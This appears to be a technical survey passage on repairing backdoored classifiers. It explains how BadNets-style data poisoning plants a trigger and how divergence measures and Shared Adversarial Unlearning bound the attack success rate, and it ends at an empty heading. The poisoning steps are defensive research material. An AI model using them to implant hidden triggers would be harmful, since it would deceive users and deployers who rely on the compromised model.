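# Divergence measures as training objectives for repairing backdoored models

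## Backdoored models and the task of repairing them

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The model answers ordinary inputs normally, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose. Repairing such a model means changing its weights after training so that the trigger stops working while the ordinary answers stay as good as before. One family of repair methods keeps a frozen copy of the compromised model and trains a second copy to give different outputs on suspicious inputs. These methods usually compare the two copies' outputs using a divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

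In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe an attack on users who pay someone else to train a neural network or download a trained one. The user accepts the network if its accuracy on held-out examples is high enough, so the attacker must keep that accuracy high and cause errors only on inputs with the trigger. The user's examples don't contain the trigger, so the check cannot reveal the backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested the attack by sticking a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Using models trained by others is common. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights.

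### How poisoned images implant a backdoor

The simplest case uses CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The attacker picks 5,000 of them, puts a 3×3-pixel white square in the same place on each, and relabels them all as one target class, such as "airplane". This attack is called BadNets. The share of altered images, here 10%, is the poisoning rate. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 1% and 5% were the most common rates.

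A classifier computes one score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The ten probabilities add up to one and form the model's output distribution for the image $x$. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is $-\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the label in the training data. On the 45,000 untouched images, the network lowers the loss by learning to recognise what the picture shows. On the 5,000 altered images, it does so by learning to respond to the white square, which predicts the label perfectly while the rest of the picture predicts it poorly. A network has enough capacity to learn both rules. Gu and colleagues found that the first layer of a backdoored network for handwritten digits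 contained filters that responded specifically to the trigger.

Clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) measure the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. ASR is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class, excluding images that truly belong to that class. Without this exclusion, a CIFAR-10 model with no backdoor would have an ASR of about 10%, because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class and the model would label them correctly.

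For the 3×3 patch at a 10% poisoning rate, *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a clean accuracy of 91.32% and an ASR of 95.03%, which means the model labels roughly 8,550 of the 9,000 eligible test images as airplanes when the patch is added. With only 500 poisoned images, a rate of 1%, clean accuracy was 93.14% and the ASR was 74.73%. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark on which much of this research relies, reports that the same type of network reaches 93.65% when trained on untampered data. A buyer who tested the 1% model on clean images would therefore see a shortfall of about half a percentage point.

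Later attacks use triggers that are harder to spot. Blended lays a faint second picture over the whole image, WaNet bends the image slightly, and Input-Aware generates a different trigger for every image. A repair method that works against the white square may fail on these attacks.

### What the defender has to work with

Usually the defender has the compromised model and a small set of trusted examples, called the clean set, but knows neither the trigger nor the target class. In BackdoorBench experiments, the clean set is typically 5% the size of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed start from an already trained model. They consider it unrealistic to require clean examples from the original training data, and suggest that a defender could more plausibly obtain new examples of the same kind.

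In other cases the defender has the training data and has found the poisoned examples in it, for instance because the loss on them tends to fall unusually fast early in training or because the model's internal activations on them form a separate cluster. These examples make up a forget set, whose influence the defender wants to remove from the model. Every image in the forget set carries the trigger and is falsely labeled with the target class, so the defender can test directly whether the trigger still activates the backdoor. This puts the defender in a much stronger position than having only a clean set, which would require guessing what a triggered input might look like.

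### Why retraining or more training may not help

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, give three reasons why discarding a backdoored model and training a new one may be impractical: limited access to the original training data, the cost of computation, and constraints on deployment. In the benchmark experiments, the main obstacle is data, because 2,500 images are too few to train a good network. Training time is less of a problem, since Wei and colleagues estimate that 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks would take over 600 hours to train on one graphics card, or less than 40 minutes each. For large models, the cost of computation is also a barrier.

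A defender who has the full training set and has found the poisoned examples can delete them and retrain if the budget allows, but the search has to be thorough. A filter that catches 90% of the 5,000 patched images leaves 500, about 1% of the remaining data, and at that rate the BadNets patch still worked on about three-quarters of the test images.

The alternative that needs less compute is fine-tuning, which means training the compromised model a little further on the clean set. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) examines why this can fail. After 100 passes over the clean set, the ASR of a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor had fallen only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The weights of the last convolutional layer had hardly changed, and the gradients that drive such changes were very small.

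Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean images has little to correct, because the model already fits those images well. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score $z_k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. If the model already gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, no derivative is larger than 0.01 in magnitude. The clean images also lack the trigger, so the loss does not depend on how the model responds to triggered images. Zhu and colleagues found that neurons closely tied to the backdoor received gradients no larger than the others did.

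Fine-tuning does sometimes work, and BadNets is the standard example. Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning cut the ASR of the BadNets patch from 93.79% to 1.70% but left an attack with a smooth, low-frequency trigger at 93.89%. The poisoning rate also matters. Wu and colleagues studied an attack that fine-tuning weakened far more at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 5%. Before fine-tuning, the model poisoned at 5% had 99% accuracy on the fine-tuning images and the model poisoned at 10% had 92%, so the more heavily poisoned model had more errors to correct and its weights could move further.

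Recent evidence shows that the good results are fragile. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) count a backdoor as cleared when the ASR is 5% or less. Fine-tuning cleared BadNets in all 11 of their runs with BackdoorBench's set-up, but in only 1 of 8 runs with their own set-up, which had a slightly different network and half the poisoning rate. On four other attacks, fine-tuning and two methods built on it cleared 1 run out of 69. Results also vary beyond images. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), where the trigger is a particular person's voice, fine-tuning on clean speech lowered the backdoor's success rate in the speech-recognition model Whisper-medium to 2.3% or less. In a model based on Qwen2.5-3B, one round of such fine-tuning lowered it only from 46.5% to 32.5%. A defender who does not know the attack cannot predict which of these outcomes to expect.

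### Adversarial perturbations and the minimax formulation

To do better, the defender needs inputs that might reveal the backdoor. One source is adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, found by deliberate search, that make a model misclassify it. Models without a backdoor are also vulnerable to them, and exploiting this weakness doesn't require tampering with the training data. The search usually follows the gradient. It starts from a correctly classified image, computes which change to each pixel would raise the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. After each step, it brings the total change back within a fixed limit, such as 0.2 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The perturbation set consists of all changes within the limit. The search normally produces a different perturbation for each image, but some perturbations are universal, which means the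 same one causes the model to misclassify many images.

A trigger is also a change to an input that leads to a wrong answer. A defender who does not know the trigger can therefore search for harmful perturbations and train the model to withstand them, hoping that the search covers the trigger or something that acts like it. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, did this in two separate steps: it reconstructed a likely trigger for each class in turn, then trained the model to ignore what it had found. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, joined the two steps into a single minimax problem:

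$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le C} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $n$ clean images and their labels, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $L$ is the loss, and $C$ limits the size of the perturbation $\delta$. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that keep this loss low. An attacker would aim for the target class, but the defender does not know that class, so the inner problem instead makes the correct label as unlikely as possible.

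The perturbation $\delta$ has no index $i$ because the same one is added to every image. This assumes that a single trigger works on all inputs, as the white square does. When Zeng and colleagues simply alternated between finding a universal perturbation and training against it, the ASR varied widely across 20 runs. Their algorithm, I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), corrects each weight update for how the worst perturbation changes with the weights. They report that it still worked with only 100 clean images.

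Wei and colleagues object that the single-trigger assumption leaves I-BAU without a guarantee against triggers that vary from image to image or do more than add a fixed pattern. Their experiments, run to promote a competing method, only partly support this objection. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.21% but left Input-Aware, which uses a separate trigger for each image, at 63.36%. However, it reduced the ASR of WaNet, whose changes also depend on the image, to 3.37%. On the larger Tiny ImageNet dataset, I-BAU left BadNets at 98.31% even though its trigger satisfies the assumption, so that failure must have another cause. I-BAU can also reduce clean accuracy, which fell by 5.70 percentage points in Xu and colleagues' BadNets tests on models trained with essentially no poisoned data.

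### The compromised model as a reference

I-BAU starts from the compromised model and updates its weights, but nothing in its objective refers back to the original model. The original is useful to a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the target class, because it classifies nearly every triggered image as the target class. A frozen copy keeps that behaviour available for comparison throughout the repair. If a perturbed image causes the frozen copy to predict a wrong class, that class may be the attacker's target, and the repaired model should avoid predicting it for that image.

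Wei and colleagues built their method on this idea. It focuses on shared adversarial examples, which are perturbed images that both models assign to the same wrong class. If the defender has a forget set, a method can skip searching for these images and push the two models' outputs apart on the known bad examples.

A defender can also move the model away from the compromised model's weights instead of its outputs. Song and colleagues describe one such method, D3, which drives the weights out of the neighbourhood where they started. Distance between weights is an indirect measure of the behaviour the defender wants to change, whereas comparing outputs measures it directly. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, can change the list of weights a great deal and leave every output unchanged, including the backdoor's.

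The repaired model should differ from the compromised model only on some inputs. With the 3×3 patch at a 10% poisoning rate, the compromised model still labels 91.32% of clean test images correctly. Pushing the repaired model's outputs away from the compromised model's on every input would destroy that ability along with the backdoor. The objective therefore needs a retention term, often just the cross-entropy on the clean set, to keep the repaired model accurate on ordinary images while it moves away from the compromised model on perturbed or poisoned ones.

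## Divergence between output distributions and disagreement between models

A method that pushes a repaired model's outputs away from a compromised model's needs a number for how far apart two output distributions are. Most of these methods use an f-divergence. Take two distributions over the same $K$ classes, $P = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$ and $Q = (q_1, \dots, q_K)$. An f-divergence passes the ratio $p_k/q_k$ for each class through a function $f$ and averages the results, giving each class the weight $q_k$:

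$$D_f(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, f\!\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k}\right)$$

The function $f$ must be convex, and $f(1)$ must be 0. Convex means that a straight line between any two points on the graph of $f$ never runs below the graph. If the two distributions are equal, every ratio is 1, so the divergence is zero. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, add that an f-divergence is never negative and that, if $f$ is strictly convex at 1, it is zero only when the distributions are equal.

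Different choices of $f$ give the Kullback–Leibler (KL), chi-squared and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergences, and also the total variation distance (TV), which is useful for comparison:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k} \qquad\qquad \chi^2(P \parallel Q) = \sum_k \frac{(p_k - q_k)^2}{q_k}$$

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel M), \quad M = \tfrac12 (P+Q) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

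KL is the average of $\log(p_k/q_k)$, weighted by $P$. Chi-squared divides each squared gap by $q_k$, so a moderate gap counts heavily on a class to which $Q$ assigns low probability. JS compares each distribution with their midpoint $M$. TV is the amount of probability that has to move between classes to turn one distribution into the other. All logarithms are natural. Sason and Verdú leave out the factor ½ in JS and TV, so their values are twice as large.

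### A three-class example

Suppose that a picture of a dog carries the trigger, that the target class is "airplane", and that the only other class is "truck". The compromised model's output, in the order airplane, dog, truck, is $Q = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05)$. After some repair, the other copy gives $P = (0.30, 0.60, 0.10)$. The ratios $p_k/q_k$ are 1/3, 12 and 2, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = 0.30 \log\tfrac13 + 0.60 \log 12 + 0.10 \log 2 \approx -0.33 + 1.49 + 0.07 = 1.23$$

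The same two outputs give these values for the four measures:

| Measure | $f(t)$ | Symmetric | Range | Repaired against compromised, $D(P \parallel Q)$ | Compromised against repaired, $D(Q \parallel P)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $t \log t$ | No | 0 to infinity | 1.23 | 0.83 |
| Chi-squared | $(t-1)^2$ | No | 0 to infinity | 6.50 | 1.73 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\left[t\log\tfrac{2t}{1+t} + \log\tfrac{2}{1+t}\right]$ | Yes | 0 to log 2 (0.69) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
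| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | Yes | 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The values in different rows are on different scales, so 6.50 for chi-squared does not mean a larger change than 0.22 for JS. Within the KL row, the order matters because it determines which model supplies the weights. The largest ratio is for "dog", which has a weight of 0.60 in the repaired model and 0.05 in the compromised model. Some methods remove the asymmetry by adding the KL values for the two orders, which gives 2.06 here.

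The four measures differ more sharply when one model gives a class zero probability. Sreekumar, Goldfeld and Kato (2022), in *Limit Distribution Theory for f-divergences*, define both $\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q)$ and $\chi^2(P \parallel Q)$ as infinite when $Q$ gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under $P$. A class with $p_k = 0$ doesn't make either measure infinite, since it adds nothing to KL and only $q_k$ to chi-squared. JS is always finite because the midpoint $M$ is positive wherever $P$ or $Q$ is. When no class has positive probability under both distributions, JS reaches its maximum of log 2 and TV reaches 1.

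The softmax function never produces an exact zero, but it can come very close. If the probability of "dog" in the compromised output drops to one in a million and "airplane" gains the difference, $\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q)$ rises from 1.23 to 7.71 and chi-squared from 6.50 to about 360,000. JS rises only from 0.22 to 0.30 and TV from 0.60 to 0.65. $\mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel P)$ also changes little, from 0.83 to 1.06.

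### When the divergence and the labels give different answers

The attack success rate depends only on the predicted label, not on the rest of the output distribution. Two models disagree on an input if their predicted labels differ. If the compromised model assigns a triggered image to the target class, the attack on the repaired model fails on that image exactly when the two models disagree on it.

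Divergence and label disagreement can point in opposite directions. Consider two classes, with the target class first:

- The compromised model outputs (0.51, 0.49) and the repaired model (0.49, 0.51). The KL divergence is about 0.0008 in either order, but the label has changed and the attack fails.
- The compromised model outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the repaired model (0.60, 0.40). The KL divergence from compromised to repaired is about 0.46, more than 500 times as large, but the label is the same and the attack succeeds.

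Using a different divergence does not help. The pair with different labels has a JS of 0.0002 and a TV of 0.02, while the pair with the same label has a JS of 0.14 and a TV of 0.39. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) gives the example of three classifiers that all choose the same class, two with probability 0.99 and one with only 0.2. Label disagreement between them is zero. If a defence lowers the probability of the backdoor's target class from 0.99 to 0.2, that may be progress towards removing the backdoor, but the ASR does not change until another class becomes the most probable.

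A low divergence can guarantee that the label is unchanged, but how low it must be depends on the compromised model's confidence. Li and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a result of this kind for Rényi divergences, a family that has KL as a limiting case. Let $q_{(1)}$ and $q_{(2)}$ be the two largest probabilities in $Q$. In the KL case, any $P$ with a different top class must satisfy

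$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) \;\ge\; -\log\!\left(1 - \left(\sqrt{q_{(1)}} - \sqrt{q_{(2)}}\right)^2\right)$$

If the compromised model outputs (0.99, 0.01), the right-hand side is 1.61, so the attack still works at any smaller divergence. If it outputs (0.51, 0.49), the right-hand side is only 0.0002. The attack can therefore fail at a low divergence mainly on images where the compromised model was already undecided.

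High values are harder to interpret when there are many classes. Suppose that a ten-class compromised model is certain of the target class, and let $r$ be the probability that the repaired model still gives that class. The JS divergence then depends on $r$ alone, by a formula that Schirmer and colleagues use to measure a model's error against a known label:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac12\left[\log\frac{2}{1+r} + r\log\frac{2r}{1+r} + (1-r)\log 2\right]$$

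If the repaired model gives the target class a probability $r$ above 0.5, that class is its top prediction. If $r$ is below 0.1, one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability. The JS values at these limits are 0.22 and 0.53, and between them the attack can succeed or fail at the same divergence. At $r = 0.3$, JS is 0.34. The attack succeeds if the model spreads the remaining 0.7 evenly over the other nine classes, because each gets less than 0.08, but it fails if the model puts 0.6 on "dog".

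An attack can still succeed when the divergence is high, or fail when it is low. The average divergence over many images is an even less reliable indicator, because a few very large values can raise it while most of the labels stay the same.

### A different label may still be wrong

A divergence also does not measure whether the predicted class is correct. In the three-class example, the compromised model gave "dog" and "truck" 0.05 each, so a repaired output of (0.30, 0.10, 0.60), which misclassifies the dog as a truck, has the same divergence from the compromised output as (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), which classifies it correctly. This holds for every f-divergence. Label disagreement does not distinguish the two outputs either, and both count as failed attacks in the ASR.

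*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) calls this error "trigger shifting". The repair weakens the link between the trigger and the target class, but the trigger still controls the prediction, which is now a different wrong class. The paper discusses repairs that raise the cross-entropy loss on poisoned examples. Such a repair takes probability away from the target class without specifying where it should go, and neither does raising a divergence from the compromised output.

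### Why training uses divergences anyway

Label disagreement is a poor training signal because it changes abruptly. If the probability of "airplane" falls from 0.99 to 0.60 in a two-class model, the predicted label stays the same and the disagreement remains zero. The disagreement switches to one when the probability falls below 0.5, and stays there as the probability falls further. Gradient-based training needs a quantity that responds to small changes, such as a divergence. Wei and colleagues therefore use JS divergence as a stand-in for the condition that the compromised and repaired models predict the same label.

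A surrogate loss can track label disagreement more closely than a divergence does. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) sought to estimate how wrong a classifier might be on new data by training a second classifier to disagree with it as often as possible. They constructed a loss that is at least 1 whenever the two labels agree, so a value below 1 on an input proves that the labels differ. A single threshold on KL or JS could prove this for all inputs only if it were very strict. However, minimizing a surrogate loss does not necessarily maximize disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that an inconsistent surrogate can underestimate how much two classifiers could disagree, so the resulting error estimate looks tighter than it should and is sometimes false.

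Experiments by Schirmer and colleagues suggest that divergences are better for detecting corrupted inputs, while label disagreement is generally better for estimating error rates. They compared 19 image classifiers in pairs on CIFAR-10 pictures with added fog, blur and other corruptions. JS and KL scored about 83 at telling the most heavily corrupted pictures from clean ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and label disagreement scored 79. The best measure for estimating the classifiers' error rates depended on the corruption. JS usually did better where disagreement on clean pictures closely tracked disagreement on corrupted ones. Across all the corruptions, however, label disagreement had a median percentage error of 8, against 17 for JS and 20 for KL. None of these pictures carried a trigger, but the same split is plausible for repair, because a divergence is sensitive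 to changes in the output distributions, while the error rate depends only on the predicted labels.

### Which outputs, which inputs and which direction

Knowing which divergence a repair method uses tells a reader little about what the method does unless they also know which two distributions it compares, on which inputs, and whether it raises or lowers the divergence between them.

Many methods compare a frozen copy of the original model with the copy under repair, but they differ in which one they put first. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCRUB, which uses $\mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel P)$, with the frozen model first. *f-fum* (Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to models trained jointly by several parties who keep their data to themselves, and put the model under repair first. The order matters when training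 raises the divergence. With the frozen output at (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), $\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q)$ cannot exceed log 20, or about 3.0, whatever the repaired model outputs. But the repaired model can increase $\mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel P)$ without limit by driving the probability of "dog" towards zero while still answering "airplane".

Other methods make different comparisons. For text classifiers, Chapagain and colleagues compare the same model's outputs for a clean sentence and for that sentence with the trigger inserted. To remove facts from language models, *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's output with a fixed refusal, "No idea". For image generators, *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (Novello, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's output for an unwanted concept with the original model's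 output for a harmless substitute.

The choice of inputs depends on what the defender has. SCRUB needs a forget set, Chapagain and colleagues need the trigger or a reconstruction of it, and Wei and colleagues need only clean images to perturb. The same divergence can also serve opposite purposes on different inputs. SCRUB raises KL on the forget set and lowers it on the retained data to preserve the model's behavior there.

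Training that lowers a divergence aims to make two distributions equal, since that is where the divergence reaches its minimum. Novello and colleagues point out that this optimum is the same for every choice of $f$, although the path towards it differs. Even if training doesn't reach the minimum, a small divergence can limit the effect of a trigger, as Chapagain and colleagues show using Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the KL divergence between the clean and the triggered output is 0.02, inserting the trigger moves at most 0.10 of the probability, so a class that leads by more than 0.20 on the clean sentence must stay on top. This limit applies only to sentences and triggers for which the divergence is that small.

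Increasing the divergence from a compromised model's output doesn't necessarily move the repaired model towards the correct class. For a fixed compromised output $Q$, every f-divergence $D_f(P \parallel Q)$ is largest when the repaired model puts all its probability on the class to which the compromised model gave the lowest probability. If the compromised output for the triggered dog image is (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), that class is "truck". Fully maximising the divergence would therefore stop the attack on this image but still misclassify it, so the objective needs another term, or an early stop, to recover the correct class.

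The method of Wei and colleagues changes the image, not the weights, to lower JS and find images on which the two models agree. It then uses a separate loss to change the weights so that the repaired model stops predicting the wrong label the two models shared. The table lists these combinations, with "original" for the model before repair or unlearning and "new" for the copy whose weights change.

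| Method | Distributions compared | Inputs | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Original and new model, by JS | Perturbed clean images | Lowered by the search for perturbations; a different loss updates the weights |
| Kurmanji and colleagues | Original and new model, by KL with the original first | Forget set and retained data | Raised on the forget set, lowered on retained data |
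| Karimian and colleagues | New and original model, by KL, JS or chi-squared with the new model first | Forget set and retained data | Raised on the forget set, lowered on retained data |
| Chapagain and colleagues | New model's outputs with and without the trigger, by KL in both orders | Clean sentences and their triggered versions | Lowered |
| Singh and colleagues | New model and a fixed refusal, or new and original model, by JS | Questions to forget, or retained data | Lowered in both cases |
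| Novello and colleagues | Original model on a substitute concept and new model on the unwanted one, by various f-divergences | Prompts for image generation | Lowered |

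## Why disagreement on perturbed inputs limits backdoor risk

If a trigger works on the compromised model for a given image, it fails on the repaired model exactly when the two models disagree on the triggered image. Wei and colleagues use this fact to bound the attack success rate. If the two models never make the same mistake on a perturbed image, and the perturbations considered include the trigger, then the trigger no longer works on any image where it used to work. A defender can aim for this kind of disagreement without knowing the trigger or the target class.

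### Backdoor risk and adversarial risk

The argument concerns the clean-set images whose true class is not the target class. Let there be $n$ of them, with images $x_i$ and labels $y_i$. Let $t$ be the target class and $T(x_i)$ the image with the trigger added. The compromised model predicts the label $h_0(x)$ and the repaired model predicts $h(x)$. The backdoor risk is the share of these images that the repaired model assigns to the target class when they carry the trigger:

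$$R_{\text{bd}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[h(T(x_i)) = t\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Backdoor risk is therefore the ASR measured on the clean set instead of the test set. Ideally, the defender would minimise the error rate on clean images plus some multiple of the backdoor risk, but computing the backdoor risk requires knowing the trigger and the target class.

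Adversarial risk requires neither. It is the share of the same images for which at least one perturbation in the perturbation set $S$ makes the repaired model wrong:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta_i \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x_i+\delta_i) \neq y_i\big]$$

Unlike in I-BAU's objective, each image has its own perturbation $\delta_i$.

The main assumption is that, for every image, the change made by the trigger, $T(x_i) - x_i$, belongs to $S$. If the trigger makes the repaired model label a dog as an airplane, this change is a perturbation in $S$ that causes an error on that image. Every image that counts towards the backdoor risk therefore also counts towards the adversarial risk, so $R_{\text{bd}} \le R_{\text{adv}}$.

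This inequality gives a reason to use ordinary adversarial training, which lowers $R_{\text{adv}}$, but the bound can be very loose. Wei and colleagues adversarially trained a model with a Blended backdoor on Tiny ImageNet for 100 passes over the clean set. They report a gap of 96.41 percentage points between the two risks, so the adversarial risk was above 96% and the backdoor risk was below 4%. The backdoor risk also fluctuated during training, and clean accuracy dropped considerably. Much of the training went into resisting perturbations unrelated to the backdoor.

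### Three types of adversarial example

To find the perturbations that matter, Wei and colleagues compare the repaired model's mistakes with the compromised model's predictions on the same perturbed images.

| Type | Compromised model predicts | Repaired model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| I, or shared | A wrong class | The same wrong class |
| II | The correct class | A wrong class |
| III | A wrong class | A different wrong class |

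Suppose the trigger makes the compromised model classify an image of a dog as an airplane. If the attack also succeeds on the repaired model, that model predicts "airplane" too. The triggered image is then a shared adversarial example, because both models predict the same wrong class. If the repaired model predicts "truck" instead, the image is of type III and the attack has failed. The triggered image cannot be of type II, because the compromised model classifies type II examples correctly.

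Images on which the trigger originally failed need separate treatment, because the repaired model might assign their triggered versions to the target class even though the compromised model did not. Agreement with the compromised model gives no information about this risk, so every adversarial example for these images has to be counted.

### The tighter bound

These two rules define what Wei and colleagues call the sub-adversarial risk. Let $W$ be the set of images on which the trigger worked against the compromised model. Then

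$$R_{\text{sub}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i \in W} \max_{\delta_i \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x_i+\delta_i) = h_0(x_i+\delta_i) \neq y_i\big] + \sum_{i \notin W} \max_{\delta_i \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x_i+\delta_i) \neq y_i\big]\right)$$

If the trigger lies in $S$, then

$$R_{\text{bd}} \le R_{\text{sub}} \le R_{\text{adv}}$$

The proof checks one image at a time:

1. Suppose that the trigger worked on the image before the repair and still works. Both models assign the triggered image to $t$, which is not its true class. The trigger is therefore a perturbation in $S$ that produces a shared adversarial example, and the image counts in the first sum.
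2. Suppose that the trigger failed before the repair but works now. The repaired model makes an error on a perturbation in $S$, so the image counts in the second sum.
3. Every image that counts towards the backdoor risk therefore counts towards $R_{\text{sub}}$, which proves the left-hand inequality.
4. Every image that counts in either sum has a perturbation in $S$ that makes the repaired model wrong. It therefore counts towards $R_{\text{adv}}$ too, which proves the right-hand inequality.

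Suppose the trigger originally worked on 95 of 100 images. After some training, perturbations in $S$ can make the repaired model misclassify 90 images: 86 of the 95, and 4 of the other 5. A perturbation can make the backdoored and repaired models predict the same wrong class on only 10 of the 95. The adversarial risk is 90%, but the sub-adversarial risk is (10 + 4)/100, or 14%, so the ASR on these images is at most 14%.

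The tighter bound has no advantage at the start of the repair, when the two models are identical. They share every adversarial example, so $R_{\text{sub}}$ equals $R_{\text{adv}}$. A gap opens as the repaired model changes its answers, even if it only changes from one wrong class to another. The bound therefore limits how often the attacker gets the target class, but it does not guarantee correct answers. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, the method of Wei and colleagues reduced the ASR of one attack to 0.37%, but the repaired model labelled only 16.89% of the triggered signs correctly.

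If the trigger is a fixed pattern added to every image, the defender can restrict the search to universal perturbations, as I-BAU does, and still tighten the bound by counting only shared errors on the images in $W$. The inequalities also hold for several triggers or target classes if $S$ contains all the triggers. If the defender can estimate the target class, the bound tightens further because only errors towards that class need to be counted.

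However, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer*, found that a wrong estimate of the target class could leave the backdoor in place or make the ASR fluctuate during training. They use the compromised model's prediction for each incoming image as the estimate, because that prediction is the target class whenever an attack succeeds against the model. Their method trains one additional layer to filter out the trigger's effect and leaves all the original weights unchanged.

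### Removing the unknown trigger and target class

The sub-adversarial risk still depends on the trigger, which is needed to find the set $W$, and on the target class, whose images are left out. The defender knows neither, so Wei and colleagues remove both dependencies with approximations they call relaxations.

The first relaxation treats every non-target image as if the trigger had worked on it, so that only shared adversarial examples count. Call the resulting risk $R_1$. It can differ from $R_{\text{sub}}$ only on images where the trigger originally failed, and their share is one minus the original ASR:

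$$0 \le R_{\text{sub}} - R_1 \le 1 - \text{ASR}_0$$

Here $\text{ASR}_0$ is the compromised model's ASR on the clean set. In the 100-image example, the difference is at most 5 percentage points. If one of the four vulnerable images outside $W$ has a shared adversarial example, $R_1$ is 11% and the difference is 3 points.

The second relaxation includes the images of the target class. The ASR excludes these images, but a defender who does not know the target class cannot pick them out. The result is the shared adversarial risk over all $N$ clean images:

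$$R_{\text{share}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\delta_i \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x_i+\delta_i) = h_0(x_i+\delta_i) \neq y_i\big]$$

The defender can define $R_{\text{share}}$ with only the clean set, the two models and a choice of $S$. The practical goal is to minimise the error rate on clean images plus a multiple of $R_{\text{share}}$.

After the relaxations, $R_{\text{share}}$ is no longer a strict upper bound on the backdoor risk. Suppose that the trigger failed on an image before the repair but works afterwards. The image raises the backdoor risk, but the trigger does not produce a shared adversarial example on it, so $R_{\text{share}}$ may miss it. Combining the inequalities gives a bound that does hold:

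$$R_{\text{bd}} \le \frac{N}{n} R_{\text{share}} + (1 - \text{ASR}_0)$$

With ten equally large classes, $N/n$ is 10/9, so the second relaxation makes little difference. The last term can matter much more: for the BadNets patch, it is about 5% at a 10% poisoning rate and about 25% at a 1% rate. For WaNet at 1%, the original ASR was only 12.63%, so the upper bound on the ASR would be about 87% even if the shared adversarial risk were zero. The defender cannot compute this term either, because measuring the original ASR requires the trigger.

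In the experiments, the method worked even where this guarantee was nearly vacuous. Wei and colleagues report that the ASR fell from 12.63% to 1.23% for the weak WaNet backdoor and from 59.25% to 0.01% for the BadNets patch on GTSRB. These measurements, rather than the proof, suggest that the relaxations are harmless in these cases.

Training also departs from the proof in other ways, so a low training loss does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. The bound takes the maximum over every perturbation in $S$, but the search follows the gradient for only five steps and may miss a shared adversarial example. The training algorithm, Shared Adversarial Unlearning, also replaces the yes-or-no counts with smooth losses, one of which uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The inequalities apply to the images in the clean set, and a low risk on those 2,500 images does not guarantee the same risk on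 new ones.

### Does the perturbation set contain the trigger?

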